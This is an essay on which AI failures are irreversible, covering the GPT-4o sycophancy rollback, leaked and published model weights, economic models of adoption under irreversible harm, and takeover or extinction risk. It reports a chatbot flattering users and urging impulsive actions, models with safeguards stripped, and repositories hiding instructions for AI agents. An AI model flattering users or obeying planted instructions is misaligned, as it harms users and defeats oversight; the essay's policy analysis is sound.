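# Which AI failures are truly irreversible, from published model weights to catastrophe

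## What makes a failure irreversible, and why trial and error depends on the answer

For policy purposes, a failure is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost and soon enough to matter. Governments have mostly handled new technologies by letting people use them, watching what goes wrong and then changing the rules, and many people want to handle artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Whether that is wise depends on which AI failures can be corrected afterward. Two incidents, a year apart, lie near opposite ends of the range from reversible to irreversible.

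On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and soon restored an earlier version, as it announced in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

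In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM 2, a language model that anyone could download. Within hours Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The team publicly apologized for skipping a required check for toxic output, Android Authority reported. Several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The model might well have passed the check, but if it had failed, Microsoft could not have recalled those copies.

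The difference depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers and alter it with further training. The weights of a hosted model such as GPT-4o stay on the provider's servers, where users send text and receive text back, so the provider can change or withdraw the model for everybody at once. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Each download is a complete working copy that the developer cannot remotely change or disable.

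### The condition inside trial and error

Trial-and-error policy means letting a technology or a rule operate, watching the results and making corrections. Its best-known legal defence comes from a US Supreme Court case about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma declared ice-making a public business and required a licence, which a state commission could refuse where existing plants met the need. The New State Ice Company, a licensed company with $500,000 invested in Oklahoma City, sued to stop Ernest Liebmann, who had started building a plant there without applying for a licence. The Court sided with Liebmann.

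Justice Louis Brandeis (1932), dissenting in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, wrote that nobody knew whether controlling new investment in this way was wise, and that the remedy might prove worse than the disease. But he argued that science and invention had advanced by trial and error, that economic policy needed the same freedom, and that a single state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country".

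Those last words are important to the argument. If the ice law was a mistake, people in Oklahoma paid too much for ice until their legislature repealed it, would-be competitors lost some years of trade, and people in Texas lost nothing. The damage stayed inside the state, and the state could still reverse its decision. A state trying out a rule for hosted chatbots comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, but one that lets a developer publish weights has in effect decided for every other state as well. Later courts largely accepted Brandeis's view of the law. The 1932 ruling formally still stands, but the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* describes it as effectively superseded by decisions that give legislatures broad authority. That legal authority doesn't prevent a state's experiment from harming other states.

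The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed the case for experiment into a theory of safety in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it creates. He objected that the smallest conceivable harm can halt all change under such a rule, and that the rule prevents people from using small trials to discover dangers nobody had thought of. Wildavsky preferred resilience, by which he meant learning from error how to recover in better shape than before.

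After the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania broke down in 1979, Wildavsky wrote in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to a scientific magazine, that the accident did not refute his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. But he never offered resilience as a rule for everything, and he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe, so people would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover".

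That concession limits what anyone can prove by citing him. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) used *Searching for Safety* to argue against the bill's premise that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. The argument has force for harms that people can survive and study, but much less for the harms that Wildavsky and Weiner set apart. We can't use the theory of resilience to decide whether a given AI harm is one of these, because that is a question of fact.

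### What "irreversible" can mean

Taken literally, "irreversible" is too broad to be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. Nor does permanence alone make a loss grave, since a wisdom tooth never grows back but losing one doesn't call for a precautionary policy.

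Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two narrower ideas in mind. The first is lost flexibility. A choice made in ignorance can rule out other choices that later knowledge would have favoured, so it may be worth giving something up to keep them open. Economists call the value of keeping them open option value. Sunstein gives the example of marriage, where couples have reason to take far more care beforehand if divorce is difficult. The second idea is the loss of something that has no substitute. If a species dies out, or an artificial watercourse replaces a wild river, no payment or replica makes up for the loss, because people did not value the thing in the way they value money. Sunstein still treats the value of such things as finite, since people trade them against other goods all the time and only so much is worth spending to save any of them.

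Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends the two ideas from rivers to medicine and public health, with the overuse of antibiotics among his examples. Publishing a model's weights is primarily a loss of flexibility, and it may turn out to do no harm. A death to which a chatbot's advice contributed is a loss without substitute. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also includes less clear cases, in which something can be done about a loss but not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it was enough.

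Neither idea means that a regulator should always be cautious, because every option can carry irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may push a country towards nuclear power, which carries permanent risks, and firms cannot recover the money they sink into new equipment. Similarly, a regulator who keeps a good AI diagnostic system off the market for a year cannot undo the harm to patients who needed it during that time. Sunstein argues that the decision should depend on how likely and how large the losses on each side are.

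He also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on what reversal would cost on a timescale relevant to the people affected. Cleared forests can grow back. Some greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere only after centuries, and he counts that as irreversible for practical purposes. Strict physical irreversibility, as in death or extinction, is therefore too narrow a test for policy. A more useful test is whether a failure is irreversible in practice, meaning that no one could undo it at an acceptable cost and soon enough to matter, even if undoing it is physically possible. The copies of WizardLM 2 meet this test. Each copy is easy to delete, but someone would have to find them all and persuade or compel every holder to delete theirs. In their preprint *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) similarly class a decision as irreversible if its expected cost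 of reversal is large, whether that cost is physical, strategic, legal, financial or political.

The most important distinction for trial and error is between a harm that nobody can undo and a failure that destroys the ability to correct policy. Deaths in air crashes are final, yet fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes this record partly to technically competent operators who track even minor failures and share what they learn. After each crash, investigators, manufacturers and regulators were still there to change the next aircraft. By contrast, a ruler who abolishes courts and elections may harm nobody that day but leave no one able to reverse the next mistake. Human extinction would be an irreversible harm and would also leave no one to correct policy.

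Even a small risk of irreversible loss grows with repetition. Suppose that each of N actions has the same small probability p of causing such a loss, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, as Shu and Wei note. At one in a thousand per action, a thousand actions bring it to about 63 per cent. When people can correct errors, the damage from a low failure rate is tolerable. If a single loss would end the series of trials, a low rate does little more than delay it. The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI, since copies of one model share the same flaws. Failures would then tend to cluster, which makes both a run with no failures and many failures at once more likely than the formula implies.

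### Control comes early, knowledge comes late

Even a correctable failure may go uncorrected, because people learn of it too late to fix it easily. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reproduces his short version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have altered the design, but nobody could have predicted what exhaust fumes and leaded petrol would do. Decades later everybody could see the damage, but too much else depended on the car for it to be changed easily.

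Changing a technology late is hard partly because other technologies that have grown up around it must change too, and partly because firms and users acquire an interest in keeping what they have. Sunstein cites an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, who suspected that officials have a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down what they have already built.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people to choose technologies that are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that means keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that someone who cannot predict the harms at all cannot tell how much is worth spending on it. Croy settles for a weaker rule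 that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct.

Croy is right that flexibility has drawbacks. His objection weakens the comparison between hosted and open-weight models less, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights, and people can see this without forecasting harm. Collingridge held that people can judge flexibility from the system alone. They do need a forecast to decide whether the power to withdraw a model is worth the loss of openness and wider use.

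Regulators have also done better in the past than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm by familiar routes, through pollutants and energy flows that chemists and engineers already understand, so regulators can know what to look for before the damage occurs. Even when regulators acted late, they often caught up, as when cleaner cars followed the millions of dirty ones already on the road. But the article counts this as success only where there are no sudden collapses or irreversible changes along the way. It also lists among the hardest cases technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI. The period of easy control can also be much shorter than it was for the car, lasting a few hours at most for WizardLM 2 rather than years.

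### Five recovery questions

Collingridge called a decision easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when its costs are small and they can remove them fast and at little expense. The definition takes it for granted that someone still controls the technology and that this someone survives the mistake. Neither is certain with AI. The following recovery questions, which are an ordering device and not an established test, bring both assumptions into the open:

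1. Does anyone notice the failure in time?
2. Can anyone stop its cause?
3. Can anyone retrieve what has spread?
4. Can anyone repair the damage?
5. Does someone remain able and willing to do these things?

The GPT-4o update is a simple case to apply them to. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that the updated model's replies endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI noticed within three days, which was soon enough to protect most later users but too late for anyone who had acted on a bad reply the first evening. Stopping the cause was easy because the company ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. The faulty model had never left the company's control, so there were no copies to retrieve, but its replies had already reached people, and a rollback does not remove a belief or cancel a decision.

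Whether the harm could be repaired is the least certain of the five questions. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns. A user who quarrelled with a friend at the chatbot's encouragement can apologise, but there may be no such remedy for someone who did something rash. The answer to the last question was clearly yes, because the company still had its staff, its older model and an obvious commercial reason to act, and outside critics and regulators could still press it. The episode was therefore recoverable as a matter of policy, even if some of its effects on individual users were not.

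A no to some of these questions is more serious than a no to others. Slow detection may matter little if the damage is small and easy to repair, and copies that nobody can recall may matter little if they do no harm. Nothing similarly offsets a no to the fifth question, because all the other remedies need someone to carry them out.

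## How irreversibility changes the value of trying something out

A trial is worth more to people who can stop it. If nobody can undo a step and better information is expected, waiting can be the better choice even when the step looks beneficial on average.

A hypothetical dam would be worth 10 to a region. The wild valley it would flood is equally likely to prove worth 4 or 14, an average of 9, so a government that must decide today should build. If the government could instead wait a year, at a loss of 1, and learn which figure is right, it would build if the valley was worth 4 and keep the valley if it was worth 14. It would then get either 10 from the dam or 14 from the valley. That averages 12, or 11 after the loss from waiting, which is more than the 10 from building today.

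Quasi-option value is economists' term for the gain from what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the dam example it is 2, the difference between 12 and the 10 the government would get if it learned nothing during the year. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages.

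The value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the chance to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A government that waits a year and learns nothing bears the losses from delay without gaining anything. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a paper in the journal Economic Policy, likewise says that the case for pausing AI depends on learning about its harms during the pause.

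Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle builds on this reasoning. He thinks that when a decision may cause an irreversible loss and regulators expect to learn more, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open. The dam example shows that there is a limit to how much extra they should pay. If waiting cost 3, the government should build at once, even though the flood would be permanent.

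Companies face the same problem with AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying a system now at a cost that can't be recovered, paying less for a pilot, and waiting. A company that waits sees how the technology develops but learns nothing about how it would work in its own offices. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision counts as an option only if the possible loss is limited and the company still has a real choice at the end. Some AI trials fail one or both conditions.

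### A technology that some sectors cannot give up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how fast a society should adopt a technology that it may be unable to abandon. Their model economy has many sectors, such as schools and banks, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses. If so, this disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back. They don't model why a sector would get stuck, but their example is schools that may be unable to remove chatbots even after it is clear that students learn less.

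A planner who wants the most output over time, after subtracting damage, should let a sector adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits that sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. It is the current annual rate at which people expect the disaster to arrive (μλ), times the chance of being unable to switch back (η), times what a stuck sector loses. A stuck sector loses all the future output of the old technology, which grows at g_O and which the planner discounts at rate ρ, minus whatever the new technology still yields once damage δ has reduced its output. In the main case δ is at least as large as α, so a stuck sector's output is zero or negative, and subtracting a negative output makes the loss bigger.

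If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and so would the right side. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it outperforms the old one. The only reason to delay in this model is the risk that a sector will be unable to switch back.

Adoption should be gradual because the case for it strengthens over time. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, μ, while the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Sectors with the least potential damage should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones last. Adoption also speeds up later because expected damage is proportional to μ, so once μ is small, halving it roughly doubles the damage that the planner can tolerate.

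Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a disaster probability that starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster. They got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less severe misuse. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

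In the paper's model, a faster-growing technology should enter its first sectors sooner but then spread more slowly. This assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the harm to a sector that can't stop using it also grows faster. Faster growth also makes delay matter less relative to what is at stake, because most of the benefit lies far in the future and a few lost years take little from the total. With the paper's numbers in the formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years and the slower one after about 18, but by year 30 the faster technology should be in about 14 per cent of sectors and the slower one in about 29 per cent.

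The result depends heavily on how damage grows. An earlier draft, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), shows that faster growth calls for faster adoption if damage stays fixed while the technology improves, or if the damage is smaller than the output. The assumption that damage rises with capability seems fair for deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks. It is much less convincing for harm from mistakes, since a model that gives better medical advice may hurt fewer patients.

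Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation could ruin a democracy while earning money for the platform that carries it. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but a regulator would need a lot of information to set it. A simpler rule that bars use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would still be better than no regulation.

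### When only use reveals the harm

In that model, the probability μ falls over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can discover harm only by using the technology.

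Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that it is harmful, and values a benefit in the second period at a fraction β of the same benefit now. (Gans writes δ for this fraction, but δ already stands for damage above.) If a share x of the economy adopts in the first period and the technology is harmful, the planner finds out with probability x. The planner therefore knows after full adoption whether the technology is harmful, but learns nothing if no one adopts it.

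Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the discount factor β is 0.9 and the probability of harm is 0.3. Full adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period, so a planner who considered only that period would refuse. But there is a 0.7 chance that the technology proves harmless and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. If the technology proves harmful, the planner stops and loses nothing more. The trial is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43, and the planner should start it.

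If the same trial is irreversible, the planner learns just as much but cannot act on it, so the second period also brings −0.2 on average, or −0.18 after discounting. The total is −0.38, so the trial should not start. Making the trial reversible would raise the best available result from 0, for doing nothing, to 0.43. It would therefore be worth a regulator spending up to 0.43 to make it reversible, for example by keeping the old system in working order until the results are in.

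By the same sum, a full reversible trial is worthwhile if b − μd + β(1 − μ)b is above zero, that is, if μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). Here that limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. The January 2024 draft has d − βb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to about 0.61. That cannot be right, because under Gans's own payoff a trial at μ = 0.5 would lose 0.55.

Partial adoption matters most when adoption is irreversible. If the planner intends to expand to full use after a clean first period, adoption by a share x is worth

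(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what adoption would bring if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning, and it is largest when half the economy adopts. At x = 0 nobody learns anything, and at x = 1 nobody has any choice left to make with what they have learned. Setting the slope to zero gives the best share:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

At a probability of 0.2, this comes to adopting about 69 per cent, which is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting out the first period. So a planner who thinks the technology is a good bet should still hold some of it back if it cannot be withdrawn.

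At a probability of 0.3, the formula gives a trial size of about 38 per cent, but a trial that large is worth −0.065, so the planner should adopt nothing. The irreversible trial is worthwhile only below a probability of about 0.286. The draft extends the range for partial adoption to 0.329 because Gans does not compare the result with adopting nothing.

| Probability of harm | Full trial, reversible | Full trial, irreversible | Best choice if irreversible |
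|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.41 | +1.14 | Adopt fully |
| 0.2 | +0.92 | +0.38 | Adopt in 69% of the economy (+0.43) |
| 0.3 | +0.43 | −0.38 | Adopt nothing (0) |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | −1.14 | Adopt nothing (0) |

The errors don't overturn the main argument. In the abstract of the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans still concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible. But correcting the errors greatly weakens his claim in the draft that even a pessimistic planner, who expects the technology to do more harm than good, may want some irreversible adoption in order to learn. In this example, that claim holds only for probabilities between 0.25 and about 0.286.

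Economists encountered a version of this complication before it came up in AI. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about irreversible development need to change when people can develop partially rather than only all or nothing.

Reducing the damage can also make an irreversible trial worthwhile. Gans mentions investment in cybersecurity and in tools against misinformation. If such measures halved the damage from 4 to 2, the irreversible trial at a probability of 0.3 would be worth +0.76 instead of −0.38.

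### Small trials and laboratories

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. Under that assumption, small trials are nearly useless. If the probability of harm is 0.3, a planner who detects no harm in a reversible trial covering less than 22 per cent of the economy should still refuse to continue. Real trials can detect harm far better. A few thousand users may be enough to reveal a common harm, so the planner could learn most of what matters while committing very little.

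*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a press article, calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This advice differs from Gans's own model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it on a limited scale. After a test, the regulator decides between public release and withdrawal. But small trials miss harms that appear only at scale. A single school that adopts a chatbot cannot show what happens to an examination system when every school has one.

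Whether to favour Acemoglu and Lensman or Gans therefore depends partly on the kind of harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, and developers can likewise test whether a model helps with a cyberattack before giving outsiders access to it. He thinks laboratory tests work badly when the harm depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

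Some harms that people can discover only through use can be reversed, but others may not be. When users exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI restored the old version. The effect of chatbots on learning in schools may take years of ordinary use to show, and by then the schools may be unable to do without them. Neither waiting nor a quick full rollout works well for harms of this kind. The best remaining choice may be to keep some schools on the old methods long enough to compare results.

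### Caution also sinks costs

Precaution, like adoption, can be irreversible because it can involve sunk costs, as Sunstein noted. The OECD's example of a sunk cost is equipment with a single use, such as a fishing fleet. If a government makes every AI company build special testing facilities and later finds the tests worthless, nobody can recover the money. The American economist Robert Pindyck developed this point for environmental policy. A policy's sunk cost is a reason to wait before imposing it, while irreversible damage is a reason to impose it early, and we cannot determine from theory alone which reason is stronger.

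When a sector delays adopting a technology, it permanently loses the output it would have gained in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman count this loss, but their model assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. If developers improve AI largely by watching people use it, a delay would also slow the improvement, and the loss would be larger than they calculate. Even the prospect of regulation can reduce patenting. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

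In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing versions of a technology, either of which may turn out harmful, and finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning one version in advance. Firms that expect to pay consider the possible harm when they choose a version, and they remain free to use one that proves safe. But Gans assumes that firms can change versions in each period and that harm never exceeds twice the value of one step of technical improvement. These assumptions suit a faulty product that its maker can replace, but they exclude the harms for which people most often propose bans.

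### A disaster that ends the series

Both models assume that someone survives to respond to the bad news. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner responds to the disaster by switching sectors back to the old technology wherever that is still possible. In the reversible case of Gans's model, the planner stops using AI and gets a value of zero in the second period. That zero represents ordinary life without AI, but the second period would also be valued at zero if AI had killed everyone, so the total would be the same.

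The worked example is easy to repair by including v, the value of everything people would enjoy without AI from the second period on, measured in the same units. A technology that ends human life destroys v as well. At a probability of harm of 0.3, the full trial is then worth 0.43 − 0.9 × 0.3 × v, which is below zero once v exceeds about 1.6. The trial is therefore not worth running if the entire human future without AI is worth more than about 1.6 periods of benefit from AI, as almost anyone would presumably agree it is.

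The economist Charles Jones (2023) modeled an economy in which AI raises growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether the growth justifies the risk in his model depends crucially on how risk-averse people are and whether the wellbeing they can get from consumption has an upper limit. The more risk-averse they are, the less each further gain in income adds to their wellbeing.

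A simplified version shows why the limit matters. Extinction has a value of 0, the human future at present living standards has a value of 1, and AI could raise the value of that future to G. A one-time extinction risk of p is then worth taking if (1 − p) × G is greater than 1, so p must be below 1 − 1/G. If wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, G can be enormous, and a planner who follows the formula might accept almost any risk. If no amount of wealth could make life more than 25 per cent better than now, G is at most 1.25, and the planner should never accept a risk above 20 per cent, however fast the economy would grow.

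Jones's model does not include learning about the risk over time, but for extinction that omission matters less than it might seem. Nobody would be left to use the result of a fatal trial, so people cannot rely on using the technology to find out whether it is fatal. They have to learn about the risk before the trial begins, from laboratory tests, theory and smaller failures.

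## What can be taken back after model weights are published or stolen

Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, the developer can stop giving out more copies but has almost no way to get the existing ones back. Websites can delete the copies they host, and courts can sometimes order particular people to delete theirs. This makes the model harder to find, but it doesn't remove copies that nobody knows about. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when the weights of its LLaMA model leaked.

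### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply to use the weights for non-commercial research only, and Meta decided case by case who got them. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down.

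Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests under copyright law. Later in March, GitHub responded to one of these requests by removing a small program that downloaded the leaked files. The program did not contain the weights, so removing it only made them less convenient to get. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because copyright may not protect weights produced by a training process rather than a human author.

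By then people were already building on LLaMA. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released software that ran it on an ordinary MacBook. The software stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest model from about 13 gigabytes to about 4, with some loss of quality. Within days hobbyists had that model running slowly on a phone. On 13 March researchers at Stanford presented a version of the same small model that followed instructions much better. The extra training had cost less than $600.

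In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question how the company had weighed the risks. The next month Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta then had little reason to pursue copies of LLaMA, so the leak is weak evidence of what a company could achieve by pursuing every copy for years. It is better evidence of how little time a company has to respond. Less than three weeks after the leak, people had compressed the model, moved it to cheap devices and learned how to improve it.

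### How copies spread

Most weights now spread because their developers publish them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of downloads from Hugging Face, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that users have uploaded 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. Each derivative is a separate set of files, and who can remove it depends on where it is stored.

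| Where the weights are | Who can act | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's download page | The developer or the hosting site | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| A mirror on another site | That site, by choice or under a court order | Other mirrors and private copies |
| BitTorrent | Each person sharing the file; a court can act against a site that lists the links | People who share the file out of the court's reach |
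| Rented cloud servers | The cloud provider, if it knows what the customer is running | Copies the customer keeps elsewhere |
| A private computer | The owner, or a court that can identify the owner | Backups and copies passed to others |

Deleting the original has no effect on these copies, because a downloaded model runs without contacting the developer.

Removing a model from one site can leave copies elsewhere, as a malware case in November 2026 shows. Security researchers found five harmful model repositories on Hugging Face. Two hid a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer, and three contained hidden instructions for AI agents. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads before the site disabled the repositories. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that one of the files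 was still available on Ollama, another distribution site, two days after the researchers published their findings.

If each download left one copy and people deleted 99 per cent of those copies, about 24 would remain. The number could be lower, because some of the downloads may have been automated or repeated. But these users had an unusually strong reason to delete the file, since it could harm their own computers. People who download a model because its safeguards have been removed don't have that reason, and anyone who keeps a copy can start distributing it again.

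Cornelißen identified the copy on Ollama by its digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Hosting sites can use fingerprints to find exact copies automatically. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses compressed versions and models that someone has trained further. To find those, a site has to test the models or rely on what uploaders write about them. Testing every model would be a large job, since Hugging Face has about 3.27 million public model repositories, according to Faisal.

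Announcing a removal can also encourage people to make more copies. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai said it would ban image models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short period before it removed them. Users organised an archive on Discord, a chat service. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

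Some archives now exist to defeat takedowns. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises model links that nobody can ever take down, but a BitTorrent file becomes unavailable when the last person with a complete copy stops sharing it. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that gives four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left. On 30 November 2026 its catalogue listed just 33 models, 23 of them with their refusals removed. The originals were all still on Hugging Face the next day, so for now the archive is a backup. Obscure models probably do disappear through neglect, but a regulator can't count on that for a model people want to keep.

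### Updates and licences

A developer who discovers a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old files keep working for anyone who doesn't install it. Someone who has compressed the model or trained it for a special purpose must repeat that work on the new version. Anyone who wants the flaw, for instance because it makes the model more willing to help with an attack, will keep the old version. Many users move to newer models because they are better, so the flawed version becomes less common over time, but it remains available.

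Users can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally by training the model further. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened and standard tests often failed to detect the change. The developer can't warn these users if it doesn't know who they are.

The law also gives developers no general right to recall a model. Many publish weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright permission. A developer who regrets the release has no claim under that licence against someone who keeps using the model within its terms. Other licences forbid particular uses, but to enforce them a developer has to learn of a breach and find a court with jurisdiction over the user. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

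Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI takes this approach, according to Özcan and colleagues, because monitoring misuse of open weights is difficult. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how, in 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss and trained a test copy to perform malicious tasks. The company concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available, and published it. No outside body had to agree with that conclusion first. People have since released hundreds of versions without the safeguards.

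### What Hugging Face removed and what it left up

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article by Stokel-Walker (2026), reported that the same uploader still offered another version without safeguards to users who accepted certain conditions. Models from other uploaders also remained, including some whose descriptions openly advertised cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

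CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 models for a single search term. The two counts used different methods, so we can't use the gap between them to estimate how fast the number is growing. Both depend on labels, and neither measures how many of the models work well or how many people use them for crime.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model without safeguards may be able to do all of these things even if its maker built it for another purpose, such as testing a company's defences. The easiest evidence of intent is the uploader's description, which the uploader can rewrite in a minute without changing the model. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left others, so we don't know whether the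 description was the reason.

The site has also been inconsistent about removing other kinds of model. After journalists sent it links to models for making sexual images of real people, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Removing models without safeguards more consistently from the largest site would probably still deter people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. Removal would not settle whether the copies already downloaded do lasting damage.

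Some people use open-weight models through a hosted service and never download the weights. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that runs altered open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, for its customers. The company can block customers, and a cloud provider or a court could shut down the service. But the company does not control the underlying weights, so anyone else who has them could open a similar service.

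### What a provider can withdraw

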